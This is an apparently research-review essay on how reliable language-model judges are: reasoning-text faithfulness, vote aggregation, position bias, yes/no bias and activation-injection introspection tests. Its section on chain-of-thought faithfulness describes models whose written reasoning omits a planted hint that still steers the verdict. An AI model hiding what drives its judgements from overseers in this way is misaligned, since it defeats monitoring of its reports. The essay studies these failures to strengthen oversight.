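| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 27 (47%) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37 | 13 (35%) |

In these cases the judges typically overrode two opposing items. The result for gpt-oss-120b is especially relevant to the token probabilities because its verdicts were all close to certainty. The absence of an alternative verdict at the verdict position is therefore poor evidence that the judge found nothing in favour of that alternative.

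Making the list reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four judges, but it also introduced errors. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it removed 17 one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence and added 11 false "conflicting" labels on claims with one-sided evidence.

Some of the overrides may be reasonable. A judge can note a minor qualification about lung patients and still conclude that the evidence as a whole refutes the claim. Whether that is an error depends on the dataset's labels, which Xu could not confirm. Two people who reviewed 20 claims under a written rubric agreed on only 10, and never agreed that a claim should keep the "conflicting" label. The error rates are therefore uncertain, but the probabilities near 1 do not depend on the labels.

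### Do the written reasons show what produced the verdict?

If the probability after reasoning is a poor measure of doubt, an overseer might read the reasoning instead. This works only if the text reflects what led to the verdict. Researchers call such reasoning faithful, and they often test for it by planting a hint. For instance, they tell a model that a professor favours answer C and look at cases where this changes the answer to C. If the reasoning never mentions the professor, it counts as unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues, who used this test in 2023, and Chen and colleagues, who applied it to reasoning models in 2025, both found that models often left out the hint. Chen and colleagues still considered the reasoning useful for monitoring, but not sufficient by itself.

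Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute what the test proves. They reproduced the basic result on multiple-choice questions with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Among answers that switched to the hinted option, the test classed the reasoning as unfaithful at least 80% of the time. But they argue that any written explanation leaves out part of a large computation, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete without misrepresenting the rest of the computation.

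One test of whether the reasoning had influenced the answer was to replace the whole reasoning text with three dots and see if the answer changed. It did in more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model.

They also separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let x be the question, x′ the same question with the hint, c the reasoning the model writes without the hint, c′ the reasoning it writes with it, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the effects are:

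direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect comes from removing the hint but having the model continue from reasoning that it wrote under the hint's influence. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. The reasoning therefore helped to produce the answer and was not just a justification added after the model had settled on it.

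They also tested whether more attempts would make the reasoning more likely to mention the hint. With 16 reasoning texts per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the two Llama models. For hints hidden in metadata or in the layout of the examples, extra attempts made little difference. These figures are less reliable than the others because only 36% of the mentions reported by the checking model were real, by the researchers' own annotation, and checking 16 texts per question gave it more chances to report a false one.

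Zaman and Srivastava are right that an unmentioned hint does not make the whole text a fabrication. But their indirect effect does little to help an overseer learn why a judge ruled as it did. Suppose a judge prefers a response because a note says that a famous laboratory wrote it. Its reasoning might praise the clarity of the response and never mention the note, yet still carry the note's influence to the verdict. A reader would see an argument about clarity, and VERDI's comparison of the steps with the verdict would not reveal the problem, because the two agree.

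The experiments tested models answering questions, and judges comparing responses might mention such influences more or less often. The written reasons are still worth checking for verifiable errors, such as a wrong sum or a misquoted document. To find out whether an irrelevant note affects a judge, it is safer to remove the note and see whether the verdict changes.

### Sampling many verdicts

The judge's uncertainty lies in which argument it happens to write, and the verdict follows from that argument, so an overseer can estimate the uncertainty by having the judge reason about the same case several times. If the probability of "yes" after each reasoning text is close to 0 or 1, the average of those probabilities is close to the share of "yes" verdicts, so counting verdicts is enough. In a test on 438 comparisons, Bai and colleagues averaged the probabilities from five reasoning texts and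 got slightly higher accuracy than with one.

This method also works without access to token probabilities. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), the strongest judge, Astra, did not provide logprobs, so the researchers could not have it answer first and pass on the cases where it was uncertain. They had to put a cheaper model with a built-in probability first. Repeated verdicts from Astra would have given them a measure of its uncertainty, at a higher price.

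Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied how to use the votes. Their judges compared two responses and could prefer either one or declare a tie. A majority vote treats a 5-to-4 split and a 9-to-0 split alike. To keep the difference, the researchers turned the counts into two numbers, where a is the number of votes for the first response, b the number for the second, t the number of ties and n the total:

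margin: s = ½ ln[(a + 1)/(b + 1)]

ties: k = ln[(t + 1)/(n + 1)]

The method then gives the first response a weight of exp(βs), the second exp(−βs), and a tie exp(η + γk), and divides each weight by the sum of all three to get probabilities. It learns β, γ and η from a small set of labelled comparisons. Calling the worse response better counts as two errors, and confusing a preference with a tie counts as one. The expected error is therefore lowest when the method prefers a response only if its probability is above one half, and otherwise declares a tie.

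With β, γ and η all set to 1 for illustration, nine votes split 5 to 4 give the first response a probability of 0.48, so the method returns a tie. A 9 to 0 split raises that probability to 0.84, and the first response wins. On machine translations and on RewardBench 2, a collection of responses to compare, the method was more accurate than majority voting and several other ways of combining the votes.

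Dadkhahi and colleagues also tried weighting the votes by the judge's probabilities. This added little, because the probability of each verdict was close to 1 once the judge had written its reasoning. Asking for a stated confidence did not help much either, because the answer was almost always "highly confident".

The labelled comparisons have to match the prompt in use. Across three slightly different wordings of the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash declared a tie between 12.4% and 37.6% of the time on the same material. The vote shares also depend on the sampling temperature, which Dadkhahi and colleagues set to 0.5. At a temperature near zero, the judge writes almost the same text each time, so the votes agree even when the case is doubtful.

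The main cost is that every vote needs a full reasoning text. If the judge writes 500 tokens per case, 20 votes take 10,000 tokens, whereas a direct read of P(yes) takes one. The result is also imprecise. If the true share of "yes" verdicts is p, the standard error of the share among n votes is:

√[p(1 − p)/n]

For p = 0.67, the standard error of the vote share is about 0.11 with 20 votes, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 88. Strict limits on false alarms are even harder to meet, because they depend on the few safe texts with the highest scores. A safe text that the judge would call unsafe in 80% of its attempts has about a 1% chance of getting 20 "unsafe" votes out of 20, which would make it indistinguishable from a text the judge always calls unsafe. More votes reduce this kind of error, but not mistakes the judge repeats in every attempt. For example, a judge that always adds 33 and 19 without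 removing the overlap will approve the wrong answer of 52 every time.

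## How much does the order of the options decide the verdict?

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer one of two responses because of its place in the prompt. Taking more votes does not expose this bias, or any other error caused by the prompt's layout, because every vote uses the same layout. Zheng and colleagues described position bias in 2023, in the paper that made pairwise judging by language models popular. Early studies mostly found that judges favoured the first response, but recent judges can favour either one.

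A label preference is a preference for a name such as "A", wherever that name appears. Most prompts call the first response A and the second B, so swapping the responses but leaving the letters in place measures the label preference and the preference for the first position together. Separating them requires some prompts that label the first response B. Suppose a judge choosing between equally good responses picks the first one 70% of the time when it is labelled A and 60% of the time when it is labelled B. The log-odds of picking the first response are then 0.85 and 0.41. Their average, 0.63, is the preference for the first position, and half their difference, 0.22, is the preference for the letter A.

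### A quality term and a position term

A simple model describes what happens when an overseer presents the same pair in both orders. For one of the two responses:

log-odds when it comes first = d + b

log-odds when it comes second = d − b

The quality term d is how much better the judge finds this response than the other. The position term b is positive if the judge favours the response shown first and negative if it favours the one shown second. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fit versions of this model with one position term per judge.

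The average of the log-odds from the two orders gives d, the quality term, and half their difference gives b, the position term. Suppose a judge gives a response a probability of 0.80 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so d is 0.49 and b is 0.90. Without the position term, the judge would choose this response 62% of the time. Between two equally good responses, it would choose the first 71% of the time. An overseer who used only one order would see d + b or d − b, and could not separate the effect of quality from that of position.

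### What a flip rate mixes together

Most studies report a flip rate, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same position in both orders. If a judge always writes its more probable answer, the model predicts a flip exactly when d is smaller in magnitude than b. The same judge will therefore flip more often on closely matched pairs, so the flip rate depends on the test set as well as the judge.

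Chance also produces flips when a judge is undecided, even if it has no position bias. If the judge above had no position term and sampled its verdicts, it would choose the better response 62% of the time in either order, but the same position would still win in both orders on 47% of attempts.

Counting the two kinds of flip separately helps to distinguish indecision from bias. Under indecision, the option in first place wins in both orders about 23.5% of the time in this example, and the option in second place does so equally often. With b at 0.90, those rates would be 48% for first place and 8% for second. A large difference between the two rates is good evidence of bias, but a small difference is weaker evidence against it, since a judge might favour the first place on some pairs and the second on others.

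### Four judges of news summaries

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four open-weight models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs, 1,200 per judge. The longer summary initially won 74% of comparisons. Having the models revise their summaries to about 10% of the article's length reduced that to 57%.

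The judges then had to choose A or B, where A was always the first summary. The article came before the two summaries in half the tests and after them in the other half. The table shows how often the judges chose the same position in both orders of the summaries.

| Judge | Article first: first place wins twice | Article first: second place wins twice | Article last: first place wins twice | Article last: second place wins twice |
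|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

Total flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B with the article last to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first. In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Moving the article completely reversed DeepSeek-V3.1's lean, although the letters stayed where they were. A preference for the letter A or B cannot explain that reversal, but it may still strengthen or weaken the lean in each layout.

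GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest flip rate, 24%, and probably little of that comes from consistent bias. Its two rates were almost equal when the article came last. Zarei and colleagues also sent identical prompts repeatedly on 50 of the articles, and about 15% of this judge's verdicts changed from one call to the next. That much randomness alone, with no position bias, would flip about 15% of pairs, more than half of the 24%. Only about 4% of DeepSeek-V3.1's verdicts changed between identical calls, so chance explains little of its flip rate.

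The researchers suggest that judges choose by position when they cannot tell which of two summaries is better. Their most direct test gives this little support, because pairs on which a judge's verdict changed with the order were barely more alike in wording and structure than pairs on which it stayed the same. But similar wording is a poor measure of equal quality, since one wrong number can make a summary much worse without changing much of its text.

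### What an "equal" option changes

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge*, a method for combining human and machine verdicts, that forced choices cannot show how often a judge would have declared a tie. For example, a judge that picks the first response 60% of the time might never consider the two responses tied. The recorded split would be the same if it considered them tied half the time, preferred the first 30% of the time and the second 20%, and picked the first in 60% of ties.

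Offering "equal" as an answer makes ties visible, but it also lets a judge be inconsistent in a new way, by answering "equal" in one order and naming a winner in the other. When Zarei and colleagues added the option to their basic prompt, outright flips fell in seven of the eight settings, but total disagreement between the orders rose in six. With the article first, GPT-5-mini flipped on 27.1% of pairs without the option; with it, the model flipped on 12.8% and answered "equal" in only one order on another 26.4%.

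Adding an "equal" option can also change a judge's verdicts even if the judge rarely chooses it. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "equal" on one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8% with the option added. An overseer who adds the option therefore has to measure position bias again.

The option to answer "equal" worked better in a longer procedure, where the judge wrote a separate analysis of each summary and then compared the two on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. Disagreement between the two orders was 44% to 65% lower than when judges used the same four criteria without the analysis or the option. Much of the added consistency came from judges declining to choose. They answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons, and named the same winner twice on only 9% to 29%. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, it still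 switched its choice 42% to 51% of the time. Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their results do not show whether the remaining verdicts were more accurate.

### A separate bias for each judge

BayesJudge estimates how strongly each judge leans while allowing for ties. It gives every pair a preference θ and a tendency to tie τ, and gives every judge a position bias β. For a response in the first place, the scores behind the three possible verdicts are:

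this response wins: θ + β

tie: τ

the other response wins: −θ − β

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and β changes sign when the response moves from first to second position. The log-odds of winning against losing are then 2θ + 2β in one order and 2θ − 2β in the other. The tie score cancels, so the model has the same form as the simpler one, with d = 2θ and b = 2β.

The judges returned only a letter, so a single pair of verdicts provides little information about β. The method keeps many candidate values for the judges' biases and gives more weight to those that best explain each new pair. It also learns a table of typical errors for each human rater, because human labels help estimate θ.

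Zhang and colleagues applied it to three judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. All three leaned towards the option shown second, but by very different amounts. The third column converts β into a probability, ignoring ties.

| Judge | Estimated β | Chance of choosing the second of two equally good summaries | Pairs where the second place won twice | Pairs where the first place won twice |
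|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% | 68 | 38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% | 273 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% | 794 | 1 |

The range of plausible values for DeepSeek-V4-Flash includes zero. The raw counts support the ordering of the three judges without relying on the statistical model. But the prompt always called the first summary "Assistant A", so these estimates combine position bias with any label preference. The judges also ran at temperature zero, so β describes how their written verdicts followed position across many pairs and may not match the size of the shift in their token probabilities.

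Judges also differed in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested eight of them on responses containing advertising. GPT-5.4 was the only one whose estimated order effect was compatible with zero in both test conditions. Most of the others leaned towards version B, while Llama-4-Maverick leaned towards version A.

### When one position term is enough

A constant position term is a good first approximation of how option order affects one judge using one prompt on one kind of material. Liu and colleagues tested this on 65,208 existing judgements from four datasets, each with 10 to 20 judges. They compared statistical models of the verdicts by log loss, which penalises giving a low probability to the judge's actual verdict. Adding one position term per judge cut the log loss on unseen prompts by 14% to 23%. Adding a term for response length, or for whether a response came from the judge's own model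 family, helped much less.

Leaving out the position term can make a biased judge look as if it cannot recognise quality. Let D be the chance that the judge picks the first of two equally good responses minus the chance that it picks the second. For close pairs in balanced order, an analysis without a position term shrinks the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality by a factor of about:

1 − D²

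A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so its apparent sensitivity is only 36% of its true sensitivity. Liu and colleagues estimated position terms on one set of questions and used them to predict how much apparent sensitivity would shrink on another. Across 15 judges, the predicted and observed values correlated at 0.99 on a logarithmic scale.

They had to leave out three other judges whose estimated sensitivity was zero with the position term, without it, or both. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgements on swapped pairs. When b is that large, the verdicts contain almost no information about d, so a better model of the bias cannot recover d.

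The position term depends on the judge, the prompt and the task, so a value measured with one prompt may be wrong for another. Moving the article within the prompt reversed DeepSeek-V3.1's position bias. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position on SummEval, but in another study, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it chose the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions.

The size of the effect may also vary from pair to pair. Cai and colleagues simulated judges with this variation, then fitted a single position constant to each judge. As the variation grew from none to a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the rank correlation between the estimated and true rankings fell from about 0.98 to 0.93. Fitting a constant still worked better than ignoring position. A constant can therefore be adequate for ranking models over thousands of comparisons but give the wrong correction for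 a particular verdict.

A judge that sometimes chooses by position alone would deviate from the model in another way. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a language model's choices as a mixture: with probability α it flips a fair coin, and otherwise it follows its preferences. Suppose that a judge instead picks the first response with probability α = 0.2 and otherwise follows its preferences. Between equal responses, it picks the first 60% of the time, which implies b = 0.41. When the second response is far better, with d = 5, the judge picks it only about 79% of the time, whereas the constant term predicts 99%. An overseer with token probabilities can check for this by calculating b separately for easy and close pairs.

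### Written verdicts, token probabilities and reasoning

When a judge starts with its verdict and always writes the most probable token, the written verdict and the token probabilities give the same flip rate. The probabilities also show bias that does not change the winner. If a response gets 0.95 when shown first and 0.70 when shown second, it wins both times, but b is 1.05, higher than in the earlier example where the verdict flipped. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that such asymmetry is common and that a judge's probabilities for the two orders therefore often don't add up as they should. This comparison requires the judge to actually give its verdict in the first token, because forced reads inflated the flip rate in Villuri and colleagues' tests.

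Reasoning has no consistent effect on position bias in the available measurements. In Zarei and colleagues' tests of the four criteria without an "equal" option, writing an analysis of each summary first reduced flips in five of eight settings and increased them in three. Only three changes were larger than the variation the researchers attributed to wording and chance, and all three were reductions, two for GPT-5-mini and one for GPT-4o-mini. The judges wrote each analysis without seeing the other summary and reused it in both orders, so these results may not apply to a judge that reasons about both responses together, because the order can then affect which argument it writes.

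Because such reasoning pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1, repeated verdicts in each order give a better estimate of b than a single reading of the probabilities. If a response wins 16 of 20 reasoned verdicts when listed first and 8 of 20 when listed second, the shares are 0.80 and 0.40, and b is again about 0.90, although the estimate is rough with so few verdicts.

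## Do models lean towards "yes"?

A yes-or-no question has no responses to swap, but a judge may still favour one of the two words whatever the question. Yes-bias is a lean towards "yes", and no-bias is the opposite. An overseer can measure the lean by asking about the same case in two opposite ways:

log-odds of "yes" to "Is the solution correct?" = d + y

log-odds of "yes" to "Is the solution wrong?" = −d + y

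Here d is how strongly the judge favours the solution, and y, the average of the two log-odds, is its lean towards "yes". The incoherent judge in the earlier example had a P(yes) of 0.67 for the first question and 0.55 for the second. The log-odds are 0.71 and 0.20, so y is 0.45 and d is 0.25. Without the lean, the judge would give the solution only a 56% chance of being correct. A constant lean does not affect the AUROC, but it changes which solutions pass a fixed cutoff.

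With written answers alone, researchers can compare two accuracies:

bias = accuracy where "yes" is right − accuracy where "no" is right

Bias ranges from −1, for a model that always answers "no", to 1, for one that always answers "yes". In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges assessed feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which is a bias of more than 0.71. A judge with a bias this large can still have high overall accuracy. If 90% of the work were good, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would be right 89% of the time while passing three quarters of the bad work.

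Some of this lean may be reasonable. If most solutions are good, a judge that finds no fault in one should probably accept it. The lean becomes a problem when the overseer relies on the judge to find the bad ones.

### Where a lean could come from

One possible source of a lean towards "yes" is word frequency. If "yes" follows questions more often than "no" does in the training text, a model may start with a higher logit for "yes" before it takes the question into account.

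Models may also lean towards "yes" because they are agreeing with the questioner. People tend to endorse whatever a survey question asserts, which researchers call acquiescence bias, and one estimate of the effect is about 10%. A model might learn this tendency from human text or from training that rewards replies people like.

A lean towards "yes" can also come from a disturbance inside the model. Adding a pattern to the model's activations may raise the probability of "yes" relative to "no" on every question, including questions unrelated to the pattern.

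These explanations lead to different predictions. Word frequency should favour the same word whatever the question proposes. Agreement should favour the answer that endorses the questioner's suggestion, even if that answer is "no" or a letter such as "B". An effect caused by a disturbance should disappear once the disturbance is removed.

*Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models from four families on two sets of about 2,100 questions each. The right answer was "yes" for half the questions in each set. With no instructions or examples, all four families leaned towards "yes" on questions such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. When the questions came with a sentence of context, three of the four leaned towards "no", a reversal that a fixed preference for one word cannot explain.

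Bhatt and Ivanova also measured each model's preference between "yes" and "no" with no question in the prompt, and subtracted it from the model's answers. On average, this reversed the lean in three of four settings and removed only about half of it in the fourth. Word frequency may contribute to the lean, but it does not predict how strongly a model will favour either word on a particular set of questions. Bhatt and Ivanova infer that yes-bias in people is mainly social, since models that learn from patterns of words do not reproduce it consistently.

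### Does rephrasing reveal a lean towards "no"?

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for agreement bias using 7,602 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question had five versions, for a total of about 38,000 prompts per model. The neutral version named two options, as in "What kind of clause is this? Just answer 'Valid' or 'Void'". The other four asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was, whether it didn't agree, and whether it disagreed.

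In English, replacing the neutral version with a plain yes-or-no question increased the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. Braun concluded that the models lean towards "no" in English, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

His counts for the 3,394 English questions also allow a different reading:

| Model | Chose the first option (neutral) | "Yes" to the plain question | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Last two columns added |
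|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 |

The claim about disagreement depends on the baseline. Braun compared the number of "no" answers to "Do you disagree?" with how often the models had chosen the second option in the neutral version. But answering "no" to that question means choosing the first option. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version, yet answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" only 1,390 times. All five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen the first option in the neutral version.

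A consistent model would also answer "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so the last column should be 3,394. Four models exceed that number by 20% to 30%, which suggests either a lean towards "yes" or difficulty with the word "disagree".

Position bias could explain the drop from the neutral version. That version always listed the same option first, which may have led models to choose it more often, and the yes-or-no versions removed that advantage. The study is good evidence that phrasing changes verdicts on legal texts, but weak evidence that models favour the word "no".

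### The direction depends on the model

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 short prompts about what follows from words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if Savir will probably be at a party, it follows that he might be there, but the reverse doesn't follow. The researchers recorded the first answer token and turned off reasoning where the model allowed it, so the results describe direct answers.

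The published bias ranges from −0.66 to +0.84. Only 9 of the 29 models beat guessing both when the right answer was "yes" and when it was "no".

Some of the measured bias probably comes from the answer key. Suppose the premise is that Savir might be at the party, and the prompt asks, "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The key counts "yes" as correct. But the premise leaves open whether his attendance is probable, so "no" is at least as defensible. Asking whether it is valid or invalid to draw the conclusion avoids this problem. Gemma 4 31B scored about 100% on questions worded that way, compared with 85% to 87% on the versions with "true" or "false" and "correct" or "incorrect".

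The questions without negation avoid this difficulty. The table compares them with the published bias, which also includes the negated questions.

| Model | Accuracy where "yes" is right | Accuracy where "no" is right | Difference | Published bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | +0.97 | +0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95.3% | 34.9% | +0.60 | +0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | +0.35 | +0.10 |
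| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | +0.02 | −0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | −0.22 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45.0% | 99.3% | −0.54 | −0.66 |

Some models still lean towards "yes" and others towards "no", but Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B no longer appear to lean towards "no". Larger models often leaned less. In the Qwen 3 family, the size of the published bias fell from 0.84 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.17 at 32 billion, though not steadily.

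A small change in a question's wording can affect the answer more than the choice of model does. When Hasan and colleagues replaced "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?", Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" 84.5% of the time, up from 23.5%. In ordinary English, people often use the second wording to invite agreement, and the model may have read it that way. An overseer who negates a question to measure y should therefore avoid the form "Is it not...?"

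### A dispute about grammar

A well-known argument over yes-bias began when Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked two GPT-3 models and ChatGPT whether sentences were grammatical (*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, 2023). The models strongly tended to answer "yes", even for ungrammatical sentences, and often changed their answers when asked again. People's judgements were more accurate and more stable.

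Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reanalysed the 80 English sentences with Hu and Levy's direct method, comparing each sentence's probability with that of a grammatical or ungrammatical counterpart. The models scored at or near the maximum on everything except sentences with nested clauses, where people were right only 47.1% of the time. The difference in probability within a pair also predicted how many people accepted the sentence, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude.

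Hu and colleagues also gave four models the same prompt that people had seen, which asked for the answer C if the sentence was correct and N if it wasn't. The original test had let the models answer freely. With the new prompt, the yes-bias disappeared in every model except the older of the two GPT-3 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people, while both GPT-3 models stayed near chance.

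The second test matters more for an overseer because the model still has to make a judgement. It shows that much of the lean depended on the answer format. But the new prompt both replaced the words with letters and forced a choice, so we can't tell from it which change removed the lean. The older GPT-3 model kept its lean without the word "yes", so the frequency of that word can't fully explain its lean.

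In reply, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) maintained in *Language in vivo vs. in silico* that larger models still do not comprehend language as well as people do. They have a point about the task, because a model that approves an ungrammatical sentence has given the user a wrong answer. But Hu and colleagues are right, as Hu and Levy were, that such an answer does not prove the model lacks grammatical knowledge. Some of the "errors" were also debatable, since 43% of people accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original answer key marks as ungrammatical.

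### Asking a model about its own activations

Yes-bias is harder to rule out when the question is about a model's internal state. To create cases with a known answer, researchers inject a concept by steering the model with a pattern associated with a word such as "bread" while it processes text. They then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this test in 2025 and found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injections about 20% of the time. But the injection might also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so a "yes" does not by itself show that the model noticed anything.

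In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They injected ten concepts at eight layers and five strengths, then subtracted the logit for "NO" from the logit for "YES". Without an injection, the difference was −3.96. The strongest injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19, which still left "NO" as the more likely answer on average. If any rise above the baseline counts as detection, however, the model was right 97.3% of the time in this setting.

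The researchers then made the same injections but asked factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The difference rose by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999 and differed by an average of −0.01 logits.

This control is strong because it compares the shifts directly in logits. It found no sign of detection in this model's yes-or-no answers beyond the common shift. When the injection was at layer 8 or later, answers to both kinds of question shifted slightly towards "no" on average, rather than towards "yes".

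The control also does not rule out that the model had some information about the injection. A general lean towards "yes" cannot explain the model's results on two other tasks. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one it was, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

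But the sentence task could have a bias of its own. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention to the affected sentence more than to any other. That might make the model more likely to name this sentence whatever it is asked about the list. To test this, researchers could make the same injections and ask the model to pick a sentence for an unrelated reason.

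*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports the same yes-or-no comparison, with the same model, layers and strengths, so it adds little independent evidence. Its new experiment trained models to locate injections. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy on the ten-sentence task rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. Accuracy at comparing strengths, which the model was not directly trained to do, rose from 30.2% to at most 52.2%. The paper describes the skill as carrying over, but training only brought average accuracy on this second task to about the 50% expected from guessing.

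### Can a factual question detect a common shift?

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed a fixed first exchange, then removed it before asking the question. The text was identical with and without the injection, so the model couldn't detect the injection from the text.

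With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, it rose by 39.1 percentage points, from 0.8% to 39.9%. The probability changed by less than 0.2 points on 24 factual questions with clear answers, and by at most 8.0 points on six debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On four questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed by up to 25.8 points.

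The factual questions are weaker evidence than they look, because a result in percentage points cannot reveal a common shift on a question that starts close enough to 0% or 100%. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of about 4.4 in log-odds. The same shift would take a question from 0.001% to only 0.08%, well within the reported limit of 0.2 points.

The debatable questions are a better test. A shift of 4.4 would move a question that started at 50% to about 99%, a change of 49 points, but the observed change was 8.0 points. This is good evidence against an equal shift on every question, provided the individual questions, and not just their average, started near 50%.

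A weaker objection is that an injection may increase "yes" answers mainly where the model is unsure. In several conditions, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers to the questions about injection. With the explanatory document, however, answers to the question about injection shifted the most.

Two further results are evidence against the idea that injection raises "yes" answers just by disturbing the model. Random patterns of the same strength raised "yes" by an average of only 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concepts. The researchers also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, and shuffled the numbered list so that a preference for a particular number could not help. Activations near the end of the model contained up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. But this does not show that the same information produced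 the "yes". In the two larger models they tested, prompts that improved detection did not reliably improve identification.

The prompt's effect also varied between models. The document that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because Llama then reported an injection in 97% of the cases without one.

### Closer controls

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used controls that resembled the original question more closely. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and graded the written replies. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but only 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama tested this, so false-alarm rates of several per cent remain possible.

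Injections rarely changed the answers to factual questions. One exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which Qwen answered "yes" 22.7% of the time. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it named "apple" about three quarters of the time.

Other controls showed a lean towards "yes" that the factual questions did not show. Absurd questions with the same set-up as the injection question drew many more "yes" answers. In one setting, Qwen answered "yes" in 29% of replies when asked whether it had hands it could feel, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At many layers, it was also as likely to report an injection in another model, described only in a transcript, as in itself.

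Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where reports about the other model were rare. In those layers, reports about Qwen's own injections were more common than "yes" answers to any of the controls. The comparison with the other model is partly circular, because they chose layers where reports about it were rare. The questions about hands and the cow are better evidence because they weren't used to choose the layers. But their claims are less plausible than an injected thought, so a lean towards "yes" that grows with plausibility could still explain some of the difference.

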